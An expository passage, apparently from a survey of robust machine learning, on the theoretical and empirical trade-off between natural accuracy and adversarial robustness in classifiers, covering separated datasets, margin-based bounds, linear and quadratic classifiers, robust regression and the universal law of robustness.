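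A deep enough network with adversarial training approaches the lowest possible robust error on every such task. With $T$ training tasks and $N$ examples per task, Kumano bounds the remaining gap by a constant times $1/\sqrt{T} + 1/N$. Ordinary training leaves a fixed gap even when $T$ and $N$ are infinite, unless the Bayes weights already point in the robust direction. In simulations with 100 features and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.8, a ten-layer network came very close to the lowest possible robust error with adversarial training but stayed far above it with ordinary training.

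Kumano also proves that adversarial training can lower natural accuracy in this setting even with infinitely many tasks and examples. This is because more data brings the adversarially trained network closer to $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$. When that direction differs from $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, the loss of natural accuracy approaches the difference in natural accuracy between the two classifiers, which is 1.1 points in the two-feature example.

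## Separated data, where an accurate and stable classifier exists

In the striped and Gaussian examples, stability reduces accuracy because inputs of different classes lie close enough for an attacker to turn one into the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that standard image datasets contain almost no such inputs. They call a distribution $r$-separated if any two inputs with different labels lie at least $2r$ apart. Every such distribution has a classifier with 100% natural accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against perturbations smaller than $r$.

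### A classifier built from distances

Let $\mathcal{X}_i$ be the set of all inputs that belong to class $i$. Yang and colleagues give class $i$ the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{dist}(x, \mathcal{X}_i)}{r}$$

and predict the class with the lowest score. The proof that this classifier works has three steps.

1. An input $x$ of class $y$ is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other class. Its own class therefore scores 0, and every other class scores at least 2.
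2. If an attacker moves $x$ to $x'$, the triangle inequality limits the change in its distance to any class to $\|x'-x\|$. Each score then changes by at most $\|x'-x\|/r$, so its Lipschitz constant is at most $1/r$.
3. A move shorter than $r$ changes each score by less than 1. The correct class stays below 1 and the others stay above 1, so the label does not change.

The argument holds for any norm and any number of classes. When two classes lie exactly $2r$ apart, the attacker's budget must be strictly less than $r$, because an attacker with a budget of $r$ can move an input from either class to the point halfway between them.

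The theorem is consistent with the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved. Their weak features can take any value under either label, so their data are not separated.

### The distances in image datasets

Yang and colleagues tested whether real data are separated by measuring the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each training image, and from each test image, to the nearest training image with a different label. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine classes. The last column gives the value of $r$ in the theorem, which is half the smaller of the minimum training and minimum test distances.

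| Dataset | Usual $\ell_\infty$ budget | Minimum distance, training to training | Minimum distance, test to training | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

In every case $r$ exceeds the usual perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues first removed three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, including a duplicate labelled both "one" and "five". From Restricted ImageNet they removed two very noisy images and three pictures that each appeared twice, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog.

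They also checked that ordinary network designs can represent an accurate and stable classifier for these images. When they trained the networks on the test set, natural and robust accuracy both reached at least 99.9% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budgets.

Networks trained only on the training set did much worse. The next table compares ordinary training with TRADES at the largest stability weight Yang and colleagues tried. It reports robust accuracy under the stronger of their two attacks, at the $\ell_\infty$ budgets shown. The MNIST figures come from the larger of two networks.

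| Dataset and budget | Natural accuracy, ordinary | Natural accuracy, TRADES | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, TRADES | Gain-to-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.51% | 99.59% | 81.35% | 98.73% | no loss |
| SVHN, 0.031 | 95.85% | 91.83% | 1.06% | 52.82% | 12.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 93.81% | 84.46% | 0.00% | 46.05% | 4.9 |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 93.47% | 88.92% | 4.21% | 81.90% | 17.1 |

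Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic to the data. On CIFAR-10, TRADES produced a smooth network, whose scores changed about 30 times more slowly around test images than those of the ordinary network. It also fitted the training images well, with 98.9% natural and about 89% robust accuracy. Most of the loss in accuracy appeared on new images.

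Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, recovered part of the lost accuracy. On SVHN it raised the natural accuracy of TRADES to 93.46% and its robust accuracy to 58.53%. On CIFAR-10 it raised natural accuracy by only 0.2 points, still about 9 points below ordinary training.

### What a separated sample proves

The theorem concerns every input that a distribution can produce, but the measurements cover only a finite set of images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that any close pairs that exist must be too rare to appear in the test sets.

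One of their control experiments weakens this reply. They assigned random labels to all the images and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the minimum distance between differently labelled images was 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 from the test set to the training set, both more than twice the budget of 0.031. No classifier can exceed 10% accuracy on new images when the labels are drawn at random from ten classes, yet this sample passes the same test of separation. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image was also almost the same with random labels (0.476) as with the real ones (0.479).

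CIFAR-10 images are far apart whatever their labels, so a test image may have no close neighbour with a different label among the 50,000 training images and still have many among all the images that the distribution could produce. The networks trained on the test set do not rule this out, because a network could reach the same accuracy by memorising well-spaced images.

The minimum distances do carry some information about the classes. On MNIST, random labels reduced the minimum distance within the training set from 0.737 to 0.231, so digits of the same class lie much closer together than digits of different classes. People's high accuracy on these datasets also suggests that few images are ambiguous. Facts like these are much stronger evidence for a gap between the classes than a comparison of the minimum distance with the budget.

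Even a separated distribution may be hard to learn, because the distance classifier requires the complete set of possible inputs for each class and a designer has only examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the difficulty to the problem of learning robust classifiers that generalise. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves lower bounds for robust linear learning on separated distributions.

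### When only a few inputs lie near the boundary

A distribution does not need a complete gap for the loss to be small. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, define the margin rate $\Phi(\varepsilon)$ as the share of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes classifier's decision boundary. Let $f_B$ be the Bayes classifier and $f_\varepsilon$ a classifier with the lowest possible robust risk. Then

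$$R_{\text{nat}}(f_\varepsilon) \le R_{\text{rob}}(f_\varepsilon) \le R_{\text{rob}}(f_B) \le R_{\text{nat}}(f_B) + \Phi(\varepsilon).$$

The first inequality holds because every natural error is also a robust error, and the second because $f_\varepsilon$ has the lowest robust risk. The third holds because an attacker can turn the Bayes classifier's correct answers into errors only near its boundary. If 2% of inputs lie within the attack budget of that boundary, the best robust classifier loses at most 2 percentage points of natural accuracy.

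The bound can worsen abruptly as the budget grows. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, one unit apart, equally common and with different labels. Below a budget of 0.5, a boundary halfway between them makes no natural or robust errors. Just above 0.5, no classifier can withstand attacks on both inputs, and the lowest robust risk jumps from 0 to 50%. A constant classifier now has the same robust risk as the most robust classifier that labels both inputs correctly, so minimising robust risk does not favour the accurate one. At budgets of 1 or more, every classifier with the lowest robust risk has a natural error of 50%. Chowdhury and Urner prove that a budget only slightly too large can make the optimal robust classifier differ from the Bayes classifier on half of the inputs, even when the data are separated.

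### Overlapping classes and unrestricted classifiers

Morris and colleagues study the opposite of separated data. They assume that inputs can occur everywhere, including on the Bayes boundary, and let the defender choose any classifier whatsoever. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_0$ be the frequency-weighted densities of the positive and negative classes, so that the Bayes classifier answers "positive" where $\rho_1 > \rho_0$. Three conditions, which need to hold only within each bounded region, make the analysis possible:

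- both densities are continuous, and near the boundary they change at a bounded rate;
- the gap $|\rho_1-\rho_0|$ grows at least in proportion to distance from the boundary, so the two densities cross cleanly;
- the boundary may have corners but no infinitely sharp cusps.

Under these conditions, the two bounds mentioned earlier hold. The best robust boundary lies within a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the Bayes boundary, or within a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is also smooth. For the $\ell_2$ norm, smooth means that the boundary's direction changes at a bounded rate; other norms have a corresponding condition. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray had the rate $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 100$, that rate is 0.96, while $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1.

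The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the best robust classifier answers "positive" at a point that lies a distance $D$ outside the Bayes classifier's positive region. Relabeling a ball of radius $r$ around that point as "negative" removes errors in proportion to $D$ per unit of volume, because negative inputs are more common there. It also creates new boundary around the ball, where the attacker can now cause positive inputs to be misclassified, adding errors in proportion to $\varepsilon d/r$ per unit of volume.

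Near a corner, Morris and colleagues choose a ball of radius $D/2$ so that it stays on one side of the Bayes boundary. The relabelling lowers robust risk whenever $D$ exceeds a constant times $\varepsilon d/D$, that is, a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$ overall. No change can lower the robust risk of the best robust classifier, so $D$ cannot be that large. When the boundary is smooth, they can instead use a ball of fixed radius, centred further out. This replaces $\varepsilon d/D$ with $\varepsilon d$ in the condition, so $D$ is at most a constant times $\varepsilon d$.

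### From distance to lost accuracy

These bounds on distance also limit the loss of natural accuracy. A classifier's natural error exceeds the Bayes error by the total of $|\rho_1-\rho_0|$ over the region where the two classifiers disagree. The densities are equal on the Bayes boundary and change at a bounded rate, so the difference is at most $bt$ at distance $t$, for some constant $b$. If a smooth boundary of total area $S$ moves by at most $\delta$, the excess natural error is roughly at most

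$$S\int_0^\delta bt\,dt = \frac{bS\delta^2}{2}.$$

With a smooth boundary, $\delta$ is of order $\varepsilon$ and the excess error is of order $\varepsilon^2$, so halving the budget cuts the bound to a quarter. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, a budget of 0.1 moved the threshold by 0.077, and the formula gives a loss of about 0.045 points for that shift.

With corners, $\delta$ is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ and the same calculation gives an excess of order $\varepsilon$. This is no better than the margin-rate bound, because the share of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary is also of order $\varepsilon$. The true loss is probably smaller. For a right-angled corner in two dimensions, Morris and colleagues use an approximation to robust risk and find that the robust classifier rounds off the corner over a length of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The rounded-off area is of order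 $\varepsilon$ and the density difference within it is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so the corner adds only about $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ to the natural error.

Large constants can make these rates uninformative for images. In the smooth case, the distance bound grows in proportion to $d$ if the densities' other properties stay fixed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $\varepsilon d$ is about 95 at the usual budget, even though each value lies between 0 and 1. The area $S$ may also be very large.

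Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite samples from a bounded region where both densities stay above a positive minimum. In more than two dimensions, their proof requires $(\log n/n)^{1/d}$, roughly the largest gap between $n$ random examples, to be below a constant times $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ for the corner bound and slightly smaller than $\varepsilon^2$ for the smooth one. Ignoring logarithms, that means at least about $\varepsilon^{-3d/2}$ and $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ examples, respectively. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and only ten dimensions, these are $10^{15}$ and $10^{20}$.

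These numbers are sufficient, but a sharper proof might reduce them. Morris and colleagues expect gaps of order $\varepsilon$ to be small enough in the smooth case, but even this requires about $10^{10}$ examples. A flexible function class can therefore contain a robust classifier that loses almost no accuracy, while the guarantee for learning it requires impractically many examples.

### Letting the radius vary by location

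Using a single perturbation budget for all inputs may create part of the conflict between accuracy and robustness. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four equally common inputs in the plane. On the left, the points $(-1, 0.9)$ and $(-1, 1.1)$ have different labels, and so do $(1, 0.9)$ and $(1, 2)$ on the right. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is accurate and withstands every perturbation smaller than 0.1, the most any accurate classifier can achieve on the left. On the right, it passes within 0.1 of the lower point, although a boundary there could be 0.55 from both points. A fixed budget of 0.1 gives no advantage to a boundary with this larger margin, and no accurate classifier can meet a fixed budget of 0.5 on the left.

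Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, propose a classifier that adapts to such differences. It predicts the same label as the Bayes classifier wherever data can occur, and elsewhere it copies the label of the nearest point where data can occur. Each input $x$ has its own stability region, which contains every point closer to $x$ than to any input where the Bayes classifier does not favour the same label. Points in this region are closer to the class of $x$ than to the other class, so they receive the same label as $x$. The classifier is therefore as accurate as the Bayes classifier even when an attacker can move each input anywhere within its region.

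Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that no equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions than theirs around every input. Another classifier may have larger regions around some inputs, so theirs is the most robust accurate classifier only in this sense. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a vote among the $k$ closest training examples, converges to their classifier if $k$ grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples but shrinks to zero as a share of them. Slower growth can be enough for natural accuracy but not for stability, because stability requires the vote to be right throughout each region.

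Chowdhury and Urner (2022), in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy*, count an error whenever a classifier gives the wrong label or is stable over a smaller ball than the Bayes classifier. Since the Bayes classifier is unknown in practice, they estimate the right radius from the training set. Around each example they draw a ball whose radius is at most half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so balls with different labels never overlap. When every input has a definite label, the one-nearest-neighbour classifier still converges to zero natural error after random points from these balls are added to the training data. On this basis, they recommend choosing the radius from the data, although the number of examples in their guarantee grows at least exponentially with dimension.

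*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* also attributes the trade-off to the definition of robust error, which favours classifiers whose output stays constant around each input. It proposes local equivariance instead, in which a model's output changes along with the correct answer.

Changing the definition of robustness does not stop an attacker who can move every input by a fixed amount. In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's classifier is the Bayes threshold, which has a higher robust error at a budget of 0.5 than the best robust threshold. A varying radius is the better requirement if pushing an input across the Bayes boundary changes its true class, and a fixed budget is better if the attacker can disguise an input without changing its true class.

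### Stable classifiers that ignore real changes

A classifier can also be too stable. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance adversarial examples, small perturbations that change the true label but not the classifier's output. For instance, changing a few pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, while a stable classifier still outputs "3". This counts as a success under robust accuracy, which is defined on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes the true label.

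The assumption fails because norms measure visual similarity poorly. Tramèr and colleagues show an ImageNet photograph in which a perturbation of $\ell_2$ norm 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same norm is barely visible. A classifier that is stable against all perturbations of that norm still labels the pineapple a goldfinch, and one that is stable only against smaller perturbations may misclassify the noisy image. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance without this problem is as hard as solving the classification task. If every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, comparing it with one labelled example per class would classify it perfectly.

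To measure the effect on MNIST, they made 100 altered digits at each of two $\ell_\infty$ budgets with an automated method, and others by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw it gave it the same new label.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Successful, automated | Successful, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
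| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These results limit what we can conclude from the distances that Yang and colleagues measured. Their theorem guarantees a classifier for the MNIST images that is stable up to a budget of 0.37, but these people would judge that it mislabels some digits altered by only 0.3. MNIST looks well separated partly because it contains centred, tidied digits and few shapes that fall between one digit and another. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding budget is about 27/255, and Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers. The usual budgets of 0.1 and 8/255 are much smaller, so the objection is weaker for them.

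Certification does not prevent this failure. Tramèr and colleagues tested a published network with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4. On their 100 automated examples at that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 examples made by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as random guessing. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label on images that people now label differently.

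Undefended networks made this mistake less often. About a fifth of the 100 automated examples at a budget of 0.3 changed people's labels. On those, an undefended network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained at that budget never did. The percentages are rough because so few examples were involved. In a separate series of networks, those trained at larger budgets were more vulnerable to such changes, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

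A cleaned dataset can contain features that are both predictive and too robust, so natural accuracy does not reveal the problem. Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of bright pixels as an example, since it helps to identify an 8 in MNIST and small perturbations hardly change it, but it is weak evidence that an arbitrary drawing is an 8. When they rotated and shifted digits during training to weaken such cues, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

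Location-dependent radii can make excessive stability worse, because they are largest where the dataset has the widest gaps. The average distance from an MNIST training digit to the nearest one with a different label is 0.99, so the largest balls that Chowdhury and Urner allow would have an average radius of about 0.5. Setting each radius to 0.3 times that distance would lower the average to about 0.3, but at that radius a quarter of the handmade alterations still changed the label people gave.

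## How the size and flexibility of a function class change the cost

The classifier Yang and colleagues constructed for separated data compares an input with every possible member of each class. Small function classes usually contain no similar classifier, so a designer restricted to linear classifiers, or to networks with few parameters, may have to give up accuracy for stability on data where a richer class would lose none. The excess risk then comes from the function class rather than the distribution.

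### Linear and quadratic classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Fundamental limits on adversarial robustness*, limit the class stability $S(f)$ of every linear classifier, however a designer trains it. Suppose that two classes are equally common, with means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and that no input is longer than $M$. Any linear classifier whose boundary lies within distance $M$ of the origin then satisfies

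$$S(f) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|_2 + 4M\,R_{\text{nat}}(f).$$

With the weights $w$ scaled to length 1, the margin at $x$ is $|w^\top x+b|$. This equals $y(w^\top x+b)$ on correctly labelled inputs and exceeds it by twice the margin, which is at most $4M$, on wrongly labelled ones. The average of $y(w^\top x+b)$ over both classes is half the distance between the class means along $w$, so the average margin is at most this half-distance plus $4M$ times the share of wrongly labelled inputs. An accurate linear classifier is therefore unstable whenever the class means lie close together.

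The means can be close even when the classes look very different. Fawzi and colleagues consider small square images that contain one vertical line (class $+1$) or one horizontal line (class $-1$). They add a faint tint $a$ to every pixel in the first class and subtract it from every pixel in the second. In a 5 × 5 image, each pixel lies on the line in a fifth of the images of either class, so the two means differ only by the tint. With $a = 0.02$, a linear classifier can label every image correctly by adding up the pixels, but its class stability is only 0.1, the highest possible for a perfectly accurate linear classifier. The nearest images with different labels are about 2.8 apart, so by the distance argument for separated data, some classifier is just as accurate and withstands any perturbation shorter than 1.4.

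A quadratic classifier can use the direction of the line because it multiplies pairs of pixels. A vertical line produces large products within a column, and a horizontal line produces them within a row. The corresponding limit for quadratic classifiers depends on the distance between the two classes' matrices of average products. Fawzi and colleagues report that on many datasets this distance is much larger than the distance between the two classes' means. For 2 × 2 images, they show that a barely visible change makes the linear classifier misclassify the image, while the smallest change that makes a quadratic one do so visibly alters the line.

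In a longer version of this work, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Fawzi and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples arise because classifiers are too inflexible for the task. Szegedy and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that deep networks are too nonlinear. The paper also proves a general upper limit on stability for classifiers whose scores bound the distance to the decision boundary, and works it out in detail for linear and quadratic classifiers. Its experiments support the inflexibility explanation for more complex classifiers.

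Testing with random noise would not reveal the problem. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions withstands random perturbations roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than worst-case ones. For line images with 2,500 pixels and a class stability of 0.1, their bounds imply that, on average, at least 99% of random perturbations of length 1.5 leave the label unchanged.

### A task on which only linear classifiers must choose

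*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs a task in which a slightly richer function class removes the trade-off. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each of $n$ features independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. The attacker may shift every feature by up to 0.5.

A linear classifier that adds up many features is accurate but easy to attack, as with the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues. The average of $y x_i$ is about 0.02, and the attacker can move it to about $-0.48$. A classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of $-1$ and $+1$ undoes the attack, because a shift of 0.5 or less cannot change a feature's sign. The following figures assume 10,000 features.

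| Classifier | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ budget just below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all features | 97.7% | about 0% |
| Linear, three features | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| Linear, one feature | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Rounding, then adding all features | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Compared with the first classifier, the one-feature classifier gains 51 points of robust accuracy and loses 46.7 points of natural accuracy, or about 1.1 points gained for each point lost. Rounding gains 97.7 points of robust accuracy and loses no natural accuracy. A network with one hidden unit per feature can do the rounding, so the richer class need not be much larger.

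For linear classifiers that give each feature a weight of 0 or 1, Nakkiran proves that

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) + R_{\text{nat}}(f)^{\gamma} \ge 1,$$

where $\gamma > 0$ depends on the budget $\varepsilon$ but not on $n$. The proof compares two error rates of a classifier that uses $k$ features:

1. The classifier withstands an attack only if the average of $y x_i$ over its features exceeds $\varepsilon$. The expected average is 0.02, so a standard concentration bound limits the probability to $e^{-(\varepsilon-0.02)^2k/2}$.
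2. The classifier is certainly wrong on an unaltered input if all $k$ features mislead it, so its natural error is at least $0.49^k$.
3. Both quantities shrink exponentially in $k$. Raising $0.49^k$ to the power $\gamma = (\varepsilon-0.02)^2/(2\ln(1/0.49))$ makes it equal to the first bound, so robust accuracy is at most $R_{\text{nat}}(f)^\gamma$.

Nakkiran gives the expected average as 0.01, but $0.51-0.49$ is 0.02, and the correction hardly changes $\gamma$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the exponent is about 0.16, so a natural error of 1% guarantees only that the robust error is at least 52%. The true figure is close to 100%. The bound is loose because a classifier usually errs when slightly more than half of its features point to the wrong class, which happens far more often than all of them pointing to it.

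Morris and colleagues cite the inequality for all linear classifiers, but for arbitrary weights Nakkiran proves only that robust error stays above a positive constant, about 11% at this budget. The construction still shows that a trade-off observed within one function class may come from that class. The trade-off of Tsipras and colleagues has a different cause. Their features are normally distributed, so rounding cannot remove an attacker's shift.

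### What robustness does to a linear model's coefficients

In Nakkiran's task, a robust linear classifier uses fewer features. Linear regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class, permits an exact calculation of how the coefficients change. Javanmard and colleagues analysed this trade-off in 2020. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs in distributionally adversarial training*, study it with unlimited training data, together with Gaussian classification and a simplified neural network. They trace the whole trade-off by minimising

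$$\lambda\,\text{SR}(\theta) + \text{AR}(\theta)$$

for every $\lambda \ge 0$. Here $\text{SR}$ is the expected loss on unaltered data and $\text{AR}$ the expected loss under attack. Their attacker shifts the data distribution, and may move some inputs further than others if the root-mean-square movement is at most $\varepsilon$.

Suppose that the true relation is $y = x^\top\theta_0$ plus noise of variance 1, and that the features are uncorrelated with variance 1. The natural risk, in squared error, is $\text{SR}(\theta) = 1+\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2$. Solving the formula of Mehrabi and colleagues for an attack measured in the $\ell_2$ norm gives

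$$\text{AR}(\theta) = \big(\sqrt{\text{SR}(\theta)} + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\big)^2.$$

The best attack moves each input in proportion to the model's existing error on it. The attacker gains more when the coefficients are large, so the robust optimum points in the same direction as $\theta_0$ but is shorter by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$. This raises the natural risk by the square of that amount. The figures below are for $\theta_0$ of length 2.

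| Attack strength ε | Length of robust coefficients | Natural risk (1 without robustness) | Risk of $\theta_0$ under attack | Risk of robust optimum under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.74 | 1.07 | 2.25 | 2.16 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 3.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 2.78 | 6.76 | 4.84 |

The loss of natural accuracy is of order $\varepsilon^2$ for weak attacks and then rises steeply. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.89, every coefficient of the best robust model is zero, so its predictions do not depend on the input. An attacker with the same limit on each individual input does slightly less damage, because it cannot concentrate its perturbations on the inputs where the model's error is already largest.

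The dimension $d$ does not appear in these formulas, so with an $\ell_2$ attack only the length of $\theta_0$ matters. It does matter for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker, who can move every feature at once. The penalty then becomes $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The robust optimum subtracts the same amount, $\varepsilon\sqrt{\text{SR}}$, from the size of every coefficient and sets the smaller ones to zero. If all $d$ coefficients are large enough to survive, the natural risk rises by

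$$\frac{d\varepsilon^2}{1-d\varepsilon^2}.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 0.33 with 100 features and 3 with 300. Keeping many small effects on the prediction therefore does a lot of harm under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, as in the weak-feature examples.

Mehrabi and colleagues also examine random-features models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed, random first layer and a trained second layer. They plot the trade-off for 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 hidden units on a noisy quadratic function and find that the two risks still conflict. With unlimited data, adding units to an existing set cannot raise the lowest attainable value of $\lambda\,\text{SR}+\text{AR}$, because the larger model can give the new units zero weight. This guarantee does not hold when the training set is finite.

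### Smooth fits to noisy data

For finite training sets, the number of parameters limits how smoothly a model can fit the data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions and a function class with $p$ parameters. Solving $n$ equations normally takes about $n$ parameters, but they prove that a smooth solution takes about $nd$. Their theorem has three assumptions:

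- small changes in the parameters change the function only slightly, and no parameter is larger than a polynomial in $n$ and $d$;
- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all of them;
- the labels contain noise of average variance $\sigma^2 > 0$, which no function of the input can predict.

With high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is below the noise level by $\Delta$ then has a Lipschitz constant of at least

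$$L(f) \gtrsim \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With $p = n$ the square root equals $\sqrt d$, and with $p = nd$ it equals 1.

In the simplest case, each label is a coin flip between $-1$ and $+1$. Isoperimetry keeps the output of a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ near one value, so at least one of these two outputs occurs only in a region with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. To fit the labels, the function would need about half of the training examples to fall in that region, which has probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. If the class contains $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class with $p$ bounded parameters behaves like a finite class with $\ln N$ roughly equal to $p$, so a fit becomes plausible only when $p$ reaches $nd/L^2$.

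The parameter count is also close to sufficient. Bubeck and Sellke place a smooth bump at every training input, whose height equals the input's label. Storing $n$ inputs and $n$ labels takes $n(d+1)$ numbers, and if the inputs are at least one unit apart, the sum of the bumps fits all labels with a moderate Lipschitz constant. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first gives functions with fewer parameters but larger Lipschitz constants, which nearly match the lower bound. These functions store the training set, so they may not predict new labels well.

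The law depends on its noise assumption, because without noise a small smooth function might fit all the data, for instance when one linear score determines the label. The law therefore applies only to models that memorise part of the noise, and a designer can avoid it by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. Compressing a large robust network into a small one does not avoid it, because the bound for the small network improves only by a factor logarithmic in the size of the original.

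Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with published experiments on MNIST, although they call the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The predicted number of parameters, $nd$, is 47 million if each of the 784 pixels counts as a dimension. But digit images vary in far fewer independent ways, and assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150 lowers the prediction to between 1 and 10 million.

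Bubeck and Sellke predict that a robust ImageNet model needs 10 to 100 billion parameters. They suggest that the robust networks of the time, which had 100 million to 1 billion, may have been too small. The prediction assumes an effective dimension of about 700 to 7,000. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would require only 560 million parameters, within the range of networks at the time. They warn that such estimates may not measure the dimension relevant to isoperimetry, so both parameter predictions are uncertain.

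Later proofs relax the assumptions or state the constants. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives versions without the isoperimetry condition. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives the original law as

$$L(f) \ge \frac{\Delta}{512}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,Q}},$$

where $c$ measures how weakly the inputs concentrate and $Q$ is $p$ times a logarithm, plus a small term. At the dimension of CIFAR-10, with $p = n$, $c = 1$ and the logarithm ignored, the right-hand side is at most $0.11\Delta$, and $\Delta$ cannot exceed 1. Any function that outputs $-1$ at one input and $+1$ at another no more than two units away already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The proved constant therefore adds nothing at this scale, and the law is informative mainly about how the required size grows with $n$ and $d$.

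### The law for classifiers with discontinuous outputs

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. In their paper of March 2026, von Berg and colleagues therefore replace the Lipschitz constant with class stability. For two classes, they assume that:

- the inputs come from a bounded, connected space and satisfy isoperimetry with constant $c$;
- the function class is finite, with $p = \ln|\mathcal{F}|$ at least as large as $n$, and the region that each classifier labels positive includes its boundary;
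- the lowest natural risk in the class, $R^*$, is at least $\Delta$, because of label noise or because the class lacks an accurate classifier;
- the training set is large enough that $K/\sqrt n < \Delta/3$ and $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n} < \Delta/2$, where $K$ is a fixed constant that they do not compute.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier whose training error is at most $R^*-\Delta$ then has a class stability below

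$$S(f) < \max\left\{\frac{3K}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\ln\frac{6K}{\Delta}}\right\}.$$

The second term is small in high dimensions, so the first usually dominates. When $p = n$, the first term is proportional to $1/\sqrt d$, and a classifier that fits the training data this closely must be unstable. High stability is possible only when $p$ is of order $nd$.

The proof approximates the discontinuous classifier with a smooth function. The signed distance from an input to the decision boundary changes by at most one unit when the input moves one unit. Under isoperimetry, most inputs therefore lie at close to the average distance, $S(f)$, and few lie near the boundary. Away from the boundary, the classifier agrees with a function whose Lipschitz constant is about $2/S(f)$. Bubeck and Sellke's argument then applies with $L$ replaced by $2/S(f)$, and their lower limit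 on $L$ becomes an upper limit on $S(f)$. The result covers classifiers with discontinuous scores, including networks that store their weights at low precision.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate at best. In the theorem, $p$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, and each 32-bit parameter in a network adds up to 22 to that logarithm, so $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ could reach 154 million with only 7 million parameters. The effective dimension may also be far below 3,072. At 95% confidence, the sample condition for 50,000 images requires $\Delta$ to exceed 2.4%, so the theorem covers only function classes whose best member mislabels more than 2.4% of new images.

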